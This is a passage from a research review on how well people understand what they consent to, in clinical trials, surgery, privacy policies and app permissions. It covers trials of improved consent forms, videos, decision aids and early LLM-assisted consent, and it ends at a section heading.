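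Tam and colleagues pooled the cohorts with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate of understanding differs between cohorts. In simplified form, each cohort is weighted by 1/(*v* + *τ*²), where *v* is the variance from sampling a limited number of people and *τ*² is the variance in true rates between cohorts. If half the people in a cohort understand randomization, *v* is 0.00025 for a cohort of 1,000 and 0.01 for a cohort of 25. If all cohorts shared one true rate, *τ*² would be zero and the large cohort would count 40 times as much as the small one. If true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, *τ*² is 0.04 and the large cohort counts about 1.2 times as much. The pooled figure therefore describes an average cohort more than an average participant. The confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about that average, so individual cohorts can fall far outside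 them.

### Why the cohorts differ

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed 14 questionnaire studies without pooling them, so their review shows more clearly how much understanding varied between studies. Only 10 percent of participants in an Argentine rheumatology study understood randomization, against 96 percent in one subgroup of Americans questioned about an HIV vaccine trial. The share who understood placebo ranged from 13 to 87 percent. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 7 percent of participants understood the side effects. In most of the studies that tested understanding of randomization, about half or more of the participants understood it, so the review's conclusion that only a small minority of patients did is stronger than its own table supports.

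Some of the variation comes from who the participants were. Tam and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to understand placebo, randomization and the freedom to withdraw, and that critically ill patients were less often able to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries less often understood that taking part was voluntary or that they could leave. Tam and colleagues suggest that some of them may not dare to refuse because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, a participant who answers that she can't withdraw may have understood the form but judged that it doesn't describe her situation. The worry also exists in richer countries. In a small American study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include, 10 percent of rheumatology patients thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out.

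Cohorts that answered open questions scored lower on understanding the study's purpose, that taking part was voluntary and that they were free to withdraw than cohorts that chose from a list of answers. The cohorts also differed in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much any single factor contributed to the gap.

Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement over 30 years in participants' understanding of any component of informed consent. They offer four possible explanations: understanding may already be as high as it can get, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have had too little data to detect a change. It is hard to believe that understanding can't improve when some cohorts do so much better than others. A changing mix of diseases and countries could also have hidden an improvement.

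Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) published a larger, updated meta-analysis of the same question, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, but the journal retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so it is best not to rely on its percentages. Newer single studies still find some very low scores. In *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, only 26 percent of participants in a malnutrition survey in Western Ethiopia knew that the survey was research, and 27 percent knew they could withdraw.

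All this concerns consent to research, while the spinal patient is deciding about ordinary treatment. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients in ordinary care understand even less, because researchers explain more thoroughly than busy clinicians do. The evidence for this is thin. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compares trial patients with other patients at one cancer centre, and 20 percent of each group could not name their diagnosis correctly. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* covers 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery at an Ethiopian hospital. Almost all (94 percent) knew why they needed the operation, but 45 percent did not know its possible complications, and nine had read the consent form.

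### The therapeutic misconception

In ordinary care, a doctor picks the treatment that seems best for the patient. A trial is meant to produce knowledge that will help future patients, so its protocol may instead assign treatments by chance, keep both doctor and patient from knowing which one the patient is getting, and limit changes to the dose. People with the therapeutic misconception believe the trial is designed around their own treatment.

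Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, trace the term "therapeutic misconception" to 1982, when the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues published interviews with psychiatric patients in research. Although some of the studies used randomization, placebos and untreated comparison groups, many patients believed that the research, like their usual care, aimed mainly to do what was best for them. Some researchers objected that this was to be expected of psychiatric patients. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, data from the 1980s and 1990s suggested otherwise, and a 2004 report by Appelbaum and colleagues found the misconception in trials for a wide range of conditions.

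Interviews can reveal a misconception about randomization that a quiz would miss. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, a cancer patient correctly recalls that a computer would choose between the trial arms at random, but then explains that staff would enter his condition and the computer would work out which arm was "more appropriate". He could have answered a quiz question about randomization correctly while believing that the computer would choose the treatment to suit him. A staff member in the same study describes patients who agreed to join and then asked which treatment the staff would pick for them.

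Henderson and colleagues point out that researchers have never settled on a definition of the misconception, so it is hard to say how common it is. Tam and colleagues use the term for people who don't realize that success is uncertain, which gives a rate of about 38 percent. But a patient can know that a drug may fail and still think her doctor chose it for her. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues asked 155 participants in 40 trials about the disadvantages of taking part. Nearly a quarter mentioned none. Only 13.5 percent mentioned any that came from the research design, such as the chance of getting a placebo. Participants may have known of disadvantages they didn't mention, although they had every opportunity to mention them.

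Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, found a similar pattern in 80 Swedish men invited to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80 percent knew that the trial was meant to improve treatment for future patients and that chance would decide which treatment they got. Only 12 percent correctly answered the question about the added risks and discomforts of taking part, and fewer than 40 percent knew that the trial's treatments were not all standard. The question about standard treatment was difficult because radiotherapy was standard and only surgery was experimental.

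The spinal patient who thinks her risk of paralysis is one in a million has made a different kind of mistake. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses Sam Horng and Christine Grady's distinction between the therapeutic misconception and "therapeutic misestimation", in which someone knows what research is but badly overestimates the benefit or underestimates the risk. They consider the misconception always an ethical problem, while how much a misestimate matters depends on its size and the person's circumstances. Underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips, for example, matters more for a professional violinist than for most people. An assistant that checked only whether patients knew the difference between research and treatment would miss the violinist's mistake.

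### Terms of service and app permissions

A trial participant has usually had at least one conversation about the trial. People agree to software terms much more often, and hardly anyone reads them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part of it.

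In surveys, people claim to read more than this. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,272 American adults in 2019, 9 percent said they always read a company's privacy policy before agreeing to it, and another 13 percent said they often did. A privacy policy isn't a software licence, but the difference is so large that many of these respondents were probably overstating how much they read.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up to a fictitious social network. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy by using a quick sign-up option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which allowed the company to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to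 hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses. The study is better evidence of inattention than of harm, since no company could enforce the clause about the child.

App permissions are much shorter than terms of service, so length can't be the whole explanation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before each installation. Only 17 percent of each group paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Android has since moved many of these requests to the moment when an app first needs access, so the figures for attention may no longer hold. The poor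 results on meaning are more troubling, because a user who reads "full network access" without knowing what it allows is hardly better informed than one who skips it.

Ignoring the terms can be sensible. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every new website they visited would spend more than 200 hours a year doing so. The parent installing the homework app has the same problem on a smaller scale. Dougherty holds people responsible for terms they chose not to read only if the terms are of reasonable length. By this estimate, the policies are plainly too long in total, even when a single policy is of reasonable length.

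Consent to medical data sharing falls between the two. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95 percent of patients said they had generally understood a form about using their data for research. When researchers asked which parts they had agreed to, 10 to 16 percent gave an answer that didn't match the form, depending on the part. Most of the mismatches were blanks rather than contradictions. This is a good result compared with the software studies, but remembering which boxes one ticked is a low standard of comprehension.

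### Agreeing because someone asked

People also agree to requests they understand but would rather refuse. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns studied this because US police can search people without a warrant if they voluntarily agree. Courts often decide whether consent was voluntary by asking whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse, so a judge has to imagine being asked to agree to the search.

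For *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns brought 203 students into a laboratory and randomly assigned them to two groups. Undergraduate experimenters in ordinary clothes asked the first group to unlock their phones and hand them over, saying only that they would take the phones out of the room for a moment to "check for some things". The second group read the same request in the same room and predicted what they would do.

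Of the 103 students who were asked to hand over their phones, 100 (97 percent) did so, 56 of them without hesitating. In the other group, which only made predictions, 28 percent said they would hand over their phones and 14 percent said a reasonable person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students who got the request rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on average, while the other group predicted 4.1.

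The results hold for more than one kind of search. In Sommers and Bohns's later *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024), experimenters asked people for their unlocked phones in order to read the browsing history. Of these people, 92 percent agreed, while 27 percent of those who were only asked whether they would agree said yes. The gap also appeared with bags, in a more representative sample, and when people could earn money by predicting accurately. In the earlier paper, Sommers and Bohns had also asked 99 people online to guess how many of 16,228 drivers agreed when Los Angeles police asked to search their cars. The average guess was 65 percent, whereas all but three of the drivers had agreed.

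Sommers and Bohns attribute the compliance mainly to the social awkwardness of refusing. Saying no to someone's face implies that the request is improper or that the person can't be trusted, and people will agree to a lot to avoid implying either. In earlier studies, fewer people complied when the request came by email or on a flyer. Some students may also have deferred to authority, or agreed out of a habit of saying yes to polite requests that come with any sort of reason.

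Someone who only imagines the request feels none of this. Sommers and Bohns connect the faulty predictions to the familiar finding in social psychology that people explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. They also compare the mistake to how badly people who have just eaten predict what they will do when hungry, even though they have been hungry many times. Hardly anyone has had a stranger ask for their unlocked phone, so the students had no memory to draw on. Mistaken beliefs about the penalty for refusing don't account for the gap, because in a second experiment the two groups gave much the same answers when asked whether they could have refused and still been paid.

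In that second experiment, the experimenter told half the students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of those who heard this notice, 81 percent knew they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Yet compliance fell only from 90 to 83 percent, which was not a significant difference. Sommers and Bohns conclude that such notices do little because people are responding to social pressure, not a lack of information.

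The data on the notice's effect are weaker than the data on the main question. Each condition had only about 50 students who got the request, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the notice's effect on compliance runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 20. A fall of 20 points would mean that the notice led one person in five to refuse, which would make it worth having. The experiment does show that most people who knew they could refuse still didn't, so a correct answer to "can you say no?" is poor evidence that someone feels able to.

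It's less clear how many of the students acted against their wishes. They were in a university laboratory, where they could reasonably assume that nothing very bad would happen, so handing over a phone may show trust as much as pressure. In the second experiment, three quarters of those who got the request said afterwards that a reasonable person would have agreed, though some may have been justifying themselves. Seventeen students handed over a phone but said a reasonable person would not have. Sommers and Bohns concede that they can't tell which group expressed people's true preferences.

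A hospital committee that approves a consent procedure is like the students who only imagined the request. Its members read the wording with no surgeon waiting for an answer, and may well decide that anyone could comfortably say no. The experiments suggest that the committee should instead ask patients who have been through the consent procedure. The experiments don't show that software exerts as much pressure as a person in the room, and the lower compliance by email is a reason to expect less. Researchers need to test approval prompts from AI agents separately.

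### Whether better understanding would have changed the decision

A low score could mean that the explanation was bad, that the person forgot it, or that they never cared to take it in. A single questionnaire given afterwards can't separate these causes. Forgetting is part of it, since Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to name a risk, but delay had no significant effect on most components. In the Argentine study, 84 percent of patients remembered reading the whole consent form, yet few of them did well when tested. In an Italian study, patients could look up the answers in the form, so forgetting should not have affected their scores. Their scores on benefits still varied from about 35 to 97 percent, depending on whether they found the right passage.

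In other cases the explanation seems to have been given too quickly or only once. In *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial*, participants in East and Southern Africa struggled with randomization and placebo at first but described them accurately after several sessions. Lack of interest is a plausible reason for people not understanding software terms, but a less plausible one when the subject is cancer. About half of the men Brandberg and colleagues questioned wanted more information, and none wanted less.

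It is harder still to know whether people would have decided differently if they had understood more. Most of the trial cohorts include only people who had already agreed, so they can't be compared with people who declined. Brandberg and colleagues questioned both groups, and the men who joined differed from those who declined on only three of the 20 knowledge questions. An earlier study by the same research group, covering several cancer trials, found that people who joined knew more. Neither result shows how knowledge affects a decision, because people who have agreed to something may pay more attention to it afterwards, and many of those who declined never returned the questionnaire.

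*What do parents think of using informational videos to support recruitment* reports that several mothers in two parenting trials had not realized that chance decided whether their family got the programme or the usual services, though the leaflet said so clearly. One did not know whether she would have agreed had she understood. Her uncertainty is a good reason not to assume that the mistake was harmless, but it is one person's guess about a decision she had already made.

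To test whether people agree because they misunderstand, researchers have to change what people understand and then see what they choose. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, did this with hypothetical trials, giving some people an explanation of the scientific reasons for a trial's design. Their average misconception score was 24.9, against 30.9 for people who got the usual explanation. The share willing to join was 52 percent, against 56 percent, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that the misconception may not have been why most of these people said yes, although the trials were imaginary and saying yes had no consequences for them.

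## Trials of better explanations without AI

Randomized trials of better consent explanations go back at least to 1969, when Epstein and Lasagna asked 44 hospital employees to imagine joining a study. Those who read a shortened consent form answered 67 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for those who read the standard form. Researchers have since tried simpler forms, videos, longer conversations and quizzes, but very few trials have found as large a gain.

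### Forms, videos, conversations and quizzes

James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of such methods in 2004, and the news report *Study needed on consent process* summarizes their findings. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013), Nishimura, Carey and colleagues extended the search to September 2010 and counted 54 interventions, all from randomized trials. "Enhanced" forms had simpler wording, less text, larger type or pictures. Extended discussions ranged from a half-hour phone call with a nurse to several counselling sessions of up to two hours. The two reviews share many trials, so their findings aren't independent.

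| Method | Significant gains, Flory and Emanuel | Significant gains, Nishimura and colleagues | Pooled effect, Nishimura and colleagues (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Enhanced forms | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Extended discussion | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Quizzes with feedback | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | not pooled |

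The pooled effect is a standardized mean difference, which puts tests with different scales on a common footing:

*d* = (average score with the new method − average score with the usual one) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means the average person in the new group did better than 62 percent of the usual group. A *d* of 0.53 means 70 percent, and 1.73 means 96 percent.

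The pooled result for enhanced forms is hard to accept as it stands because it combines very different findings. Fewer than half of the forms produced a significant gain, and several trials with real patients found differences of only one to three percentage points. The average effect was 2.23 in eight trials where people imagined joining a study, but 0.57 in three trials with a real study, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. It was 2.60 in trials where nobody from the research team oversaw the process and 0.33 where someone did. These groups of trials are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a good form matters most to people who have no other source of information, and a member of staff can make up for a bad form.

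Extended discussion looks more dependable, though the pooled figure comes from only four trials. Nishimura and colleagues give that figure as 0.53 in their abstract and 1.03 in their text, both clearly above zero.

The number of successful quiz trials fell from five out of five to one out of three because of how researchers had run the trials. Flory and Emanuel objected that the teaching materials used the same wording as the test, so participants could memorize the answers without understanding them. In many of the trials, only people who failed the first quiz took a second one, and Nishimura and colleagues excluded those trials because researchers had not assigned the second quiz at random.

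### Shorter forms in a real trial and an imaginary one

Christine Grady and colleagues tested a shorter consent form on more than 4,000 people joining START, a multinational HIV trial. They randomly assigned whole sites to use either the standard form or one almost 70 percent shorter, at 1,821 words. According to *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017), 80 percent of people at sites with the concise form answered the question about randomization correctly, compared with 82 percent at sites with the standard form. The median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. The shorter form did no harm, which is a reason to use it, but it didn't improve people's understanding.

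In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result. They started with a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial. They made a 14-page version by cutting repetition, simplifying the language, putting the risks in tables and adding timelines of clinic visits. They based a three-page version on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration. They randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three forms online and imagine being a patient.

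| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Identified the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly on randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Likely or very likely to join | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

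Overall comprehension was highest with the medium form. Its reading grade was almost the same as the short form's, so easier words can't explain the difference between those two. The short form may have left out some of what the questions covered, and 14.5 percent of its readers wanted more information about the study's procedures. Among readers of the long form, 93 percent felt well informed, although fewer than a third could identify the most common risk.

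START's participants could talk to staff and did well with either form, whereas Emanuel and colleagues' readers had only the form, with timers on each page to keep them from skipping ahead. Emanuel and colleagues concede that a conversation with staff might remove the differences they found. They defend testing the form alone partly because ethics boards can review a form but not a conversation. Boards also often insist on adding their own standard paragraphs, which makes a clean comparison in a real trial difficult. Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already added elements of the medium form to their templates.

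The imaginary trial may be the closer match for software, because the parent installing the homework app has nobody to ask, while the hospital's spinal patient will at least see a surgeon.

### Adding a video

When Flory and Emanuel's review came out, Emanuel said that some organizations were willing to pay $100,000 for a consent video or computer program, with no evidence that it would work. The evidence has not improved much since. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, randomly assigned 1,535 people who were considering a real heart-health study at Duke University to four groups. All four got 11 pages of text, and three also got a video of about 13 minutes, presented by a doctor, an actor playing a patient or an animation. Among those who agreed to join, between 84 and 87 percent of each group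 scored at least five out of seven on comprehension. The videos made no significant difference, but scores that high left little room to improve. People who declined did not take the quiz, so it can't show whether a video helped them.

In *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video* (2025), a trial with young people, comprehension scores averaged 25.4 with both the video and the usual process. The researchers set out to show only that the video was no worse, and a video that does as well as a member of staff could save a clinic a lot of time. More worryingly, 14.7 percent of participants didn't understand why they were signing a consent form, so they fell short of even Millum and Bromwich's lenient standard.

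Pictures can help when they serve a specific purpose, such as showing risks and benefits. In an online trial that Nishimura and colleagues include, parents who saw risks and benefits as pictographs (rows of small figures, some shaded) scored 67 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who read the same information as text and 45 percent for those who saw it in tables.

### Decision aids

A consent form describes one proposal, while a patient decision aid sets out the options side by side, gives the evidence on the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out how much these matter to them. An aid for the spinal patient would compare surgery with physiotherapy and help her weigh constant pain against a one percent chance of paralysis.

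*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a systematic review by the health research organization Cochrane, pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2). They were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, so if 30 in 100 patients had an accurate idea under usual care, about 58 would with an aid. They were also 28 percent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

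This is the firmest evidence that a written explanation can raise comprehension, because it comes from over a hundred trials covering many kinds of decision. But the comparison favoured the aids. "Usual care" could mean general information, material on another topic or nothing at all, so part of the gain comes from giving people relevant information at all, rather than from explaining it better. Aids added about a minute and a half to consultations when doctors used them there, and made no significant difference to the length when patients used them beforehand.

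### Six ways to show a privacy policy

Medical trials don't show whether any of this would work on the terms that people click through at home. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 American parents of children aged three to eight, who imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone.

Two of the researchers, Brett Frischmann and Sarah Rajtmajer, had argued for a standard they call demonstrably informed consent. It requires whoever asks for consent to be able to show that the person meant to agree and understood the important terms. European data protection law already requires companies to prove that someone consented, but not that the person understood specific terms. Somebody has to decide which terms are important, and the answer will vary with the service. Ma and colleagues suggest considering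 which terms matter to users' decisions, which the company would later want to enforce and which the law singles out.

All the parents had to scroll through the same policy of more than a thousand words. The designs added "pedagogical friction", small demands on time or attention meant to help people learn. Some highlighted the key terms, put plain-language notes beside them, or split the policy into six sections with a minimum of five seconds on each. One showed the plain policy and then seven illustrated slides, also with a five-second minimum. The parents then took a six-question quiz without being able to look back, and needed five correct answers to reach the 80 percent pass mark.

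In three designs, parents who failed the quiz saw which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and tried again. Those who failed twice couldn't consent. In the other three designs, parents could consent whatever their score.

| Design | Median time on the policy | Passed first time | Passed on the retake | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | no retake | 17.4% |
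| Highlighted | 8 seconds | 19.1% | no retake | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, timed sections | 55 seconds | 30.6% | no retake | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with notes | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 7 of 38 | 40.8% |
| Highlighted, with notes, timed sections | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 16 of 47 | 43.6% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 seconds | 41.7% | 6 of 28 | 31.2% |

The pass rate was more than twice as high with the slides as with plain text, but six designs make 15 pairs, and some will differ by chance. After correcting for this, Ma and colleagues found no design reliably better than plain text. The only reliable difference was between the slides and the design with notes and timed sections. Average scores ranged from 52 to 63 percent and did not differ significantly. The study had too few parents per design to rule out a useful effect, so the slides are worth testing in a larger trial.

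That trial would need different questions, because the slides showed the key terms a second time in a form close to the quiz. One slide contained a question about what identifiers the app collects and listed the IP address and browser type, which were also the answer to the first quiz question. Flory and Emanuel had raised the same objection to the older quiz trials.

The parents found it hardest to say how the company would settle disputes. The policy commits both sides to binding arbitration, so an outside arbitrator rather than a court makes the final decision. Only 32 percent got this right the first time. Of those who got it wrong and retook the quiz, 68.5 percent got it wrong again. By contrast, 78 percent knew how to have their child's data deleted.

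In the three designs without a gate, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented (97.3 percent), as did 31 of the 32 who passed (96.9 percent). Across all six designs, 85 percent said they understood the terms. A company that counted clicks or asked users whether they understood the terms would have concluded that nearly everyone had given informed consent.

However, some of the 107 parents in the 97.3 percent figure may have known more when they consented than when they took the quiz, because those three designs showed parents the correct answers to the questions they had missed. The matching rates also do not show that understanding makes no difference to the decision. Only four parents refused, and the others had little reason to refuse a fairly ordinary policy for an imaginary app. A policy that allowed the company to sell children's locations would be a better test.

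The pass mark in the gated designs was demanding. Counting both first attempts and retakes, 67 of 151 parents reached it, and the other 84 could not consent. On the first attempt, 12 percent of parents with a high-school education or less passed, compared with 32 percent of those with a graduate degree, though the study was too small for firm conclusions about such groups. Whether it is justified to prevent people who fail from consenting depends on what is at stake.

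The study has other limits. Of the 1,207 people who began, 914 did not finish, and most of them left near the start. If the slower designs drove people away, the burden figures are too low. The six groups ended up about the same size, which suggests that no design lost far more people than the others, but Ma and colleagues didn't report dropouts by design. Every design with a retake also had a gate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

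### Conversation and correction

Extended discussion succeeded in only three of the six trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, but two of the three failures are weak evidence against it. One trial, in India, compared group discussions with individual counselling, so all the parents had talked to someone. The other had only 20 parents, all American. They scored 75 percent with an extra discussion and 66 percent without, but a trial this small could easily miss a difference of that size.

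In the remaining unsuccessful trial, which involved 113 patients with HIV, an extra conversation with the doctor enrolling them raised scores only from 60 to 63 percent. In the largest success, a nurse telephoned cancer patients after the usual consent process, and they scored 83 percent, against 66 percent for patients who got no call. Patients may have found it easier to admit confusion to a nurse on the phone than to the doctor recruiting them, but one trial of each approach is far too little evidence to tell.

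Emanuel argued that conversation worked because people learn best when they can ask questions. A phone call also gives patients more time and makes them go over the material again, and these trials don't show how much each of these contributed to the gain. The difference matters to software designers because repeating a message is easier than answering a question well.

Correcting people's mistakes also has some support. In a 1983 trial with 100 elderly volunteers, researchers had one group repeat a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. That group ended up with 89 percent correct, against 69 percent for the comparison group. In the KidsZone study, 75 of the 113 parents who retook the quiz (66.4 percent) improved their score. Some of them would have improved anyway, because some people who do badly on a first quiz are merely unlucky and tend to do better on a second.

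The parents improved more than guessing alone would explain. The software had shown them which questions they had missed, and most questions had four options, so a parent who ruled out their first answer and guessed again would be right about one time in three. The parents corrected between 45 and 52 percent of their mistakes, depending on the design. But despite the feedback, they also changed about a fifth or more of their correct answers to wrong ones. Some of those correct answers had probably been guesses.

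Most parents who missed the arbitration question missed it again after seeing the same material. A person explaining the policy could have noticed the mistake and said, "This means you can't take them to court." The advantage of teach-back over a retake is that the explanation can change to fit the misunderstanding.

### Whether the gains last and change decisions

Most of these trials tested people soon after the explanation. Nishimura and colleagues counted knowledge tested within a week as immediate. Ten of the studies they reviewed also tested people later. In those studies, all seven videos and enhanced forms improved what people remembered, though two of the videos had made no significant difference at first. The other three interventions, which included discussion and quizzes, had no significant effect on memory. So the evidence that conversation helps mainly covers the first few days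 after the explanation.

How much forgetting matters depends on the choice. The spinal patient needs to understand the risk when she agrees, but forgetting the figure a year after a successful operation does her little harm. Someone in a drug trial needs to remember that they can leave at any time. The parent's permission may let the app collect data for years, so the parent needs to remember how to withdraw that permission.

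Better explanations have had no consistent effect on how many people agree to take part. In the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, enrolment stayed the same or rose in all but one. In that 1986 trial, doctors told cancer patients everything about the study, and enrolment fell while understanding rose from 62 to 74 percent. In the trial by Emanuel and colleagues, 29 percent of people who read the long form said they were likely to join, compared with 19 percent in each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant.

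A total can stay the same even when people change their minds in both directions. The best evidence that they do comes from trials of decision aids. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reports with moderate certainty that, across 21 trials, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to be well informed and choose the option that matched what they cared about. Some of that increase comes from people who would have made the same choice knowing less. The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

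An explanation can also affect decisions without affecting comprehension. The three videos in the Duke study followed the same script, and people who watched them and joined understood about equally well. Yet 62 percent of those assigned the doctor's video agreed to join, against 53 percent of those assigned the patient's. The difference among the four groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and a gap between the highest and lowest of several groups is easy to overinterpret. If a larger trial confirmed the gap, it would be due to who was speaking rather than what people had learned.

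## Studies of AI systems that explain consent decisions

Conversations seem to help people understand what they are agreeing to. They take up staff time, but an LLM can hold them at almost no cost. Most researchers who have studied this rated what the models wrote rather than testing the people who would read it. In *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to early 2025. In 18 of them, LLMs answered questions that patients commonly ask, and in ten they wrote or rewrote consent documents. Specialists usually judged the results. Only five studies tried AI on people in a real or simulated consent process.

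Dababneh and colleagues conclude that patients who used AI understood more than patients who got the usual explanation from a doctor. They cite three trials for this, but researchers reported testing what patients knew in only one.

### Trials with patients

Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues reported that trial in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (2023). Their patients were about to have their first coronary angiogram, in which doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries to see them on an X-ray. One randomly chosen group went through the usual consent process, and the other used an early version of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored higher on a questionnaire about the risks, and the two groups were equally satisfied. The difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001), but the *p*-value doesn't show how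 large it was. Aydin and colleagues blame patients' poor knowledge partly on a lack of time, so a good leaflet or a nurse's phone call might have helped these patients too.

Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, studied 18 men who were considering a vasectomy. Nine of them used ChatGPT as well as seeing the doctor. The doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.7 for the others, and their visits were about three minutes shorter. Shorter visits don't necessarily show better understanding, because a patient may stop asking questions when he understands everything or when he wants to leave. With nine men in each group, a few very low ratings could account for most of the difference in average ratings.

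*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which patients put questions about knee replacement to GPT-4 through a physician. The physician shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, research staff typed it into GPT-4, and the physician explained the answer to the patient. Of the 60 patients who entered the trial, 55 completed it. The GPT-4 group and the comparison group began with almost equal scores on an anxiety scale, but after giving consent the GPT-4 group scored 10.5 and the comparison group 12.8. The GPT-4 group also rated their education before surgery at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 in the other group.

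That rating measures only how satisfied patients were, although Gan and colleagues treat it as partly a measure of comprehension. In *Assessment of the Factors Influencing the Patient's Comprehension of the Informed Consent* (2023), a study of pain procedures that did not involve AI, researchers could verify understanding of the procedure in only 58 (30 percent) of the 192 patients who were very satisfied with the consent process. Low anxiety is also a poor guide to comprehension, because a patient who badly underestimates a risk will probably be calmer.

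The other trial that Dababneh and colleagues cite for comprehension tested a decision aid that had no chatbot. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) tested the aid with people considering a knee replacement. Machine-learning software, which finds patterns in past cases, predicted how likely each patient was to improve or to have complications. The 69 patients who used the full aid scored 68.9 out of 100 for the quality of the decision-making process, compared with 48.8 for the 60 patients who got only its educational material.

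Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, repeated the comparison with 201 patients. Those with the full aid again scored higher (84.4 against 71.4). They also had less regret six to nine months later, and 91 percent had the treatment they preferred, compared with 76 percent of the others. The share having surgery did not differ significantly in either trial. The results don't show whether patients understood more, because the researchers left out the knowledge part of their questionnaire. They thought its questions focused too much on surgery and wanted to spare patients a 19-question test.

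The two knee trials also can't show whether the predictions helped. Only patients with the full aid answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, how ready they were to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. Asking these questions doesn't require AI, and it could explain much of the difference between the groups.

A more recent trial, *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026), found no benefit. It randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or similar problems to use GPT-4o before their first visit, after it, or not at all. The groups did not differ in their understanding of the diagnosis, satisfaction with the visit or uncertainty about what to do. Patients were not very uncertain to begin with, so a chatbot could do little to reduce their uncertainty. They also chose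 what to ask, and a patient who asks only about her main worry may never hear about a risk that hasn't occurred to her.

### A chatbot that goes through the consent form

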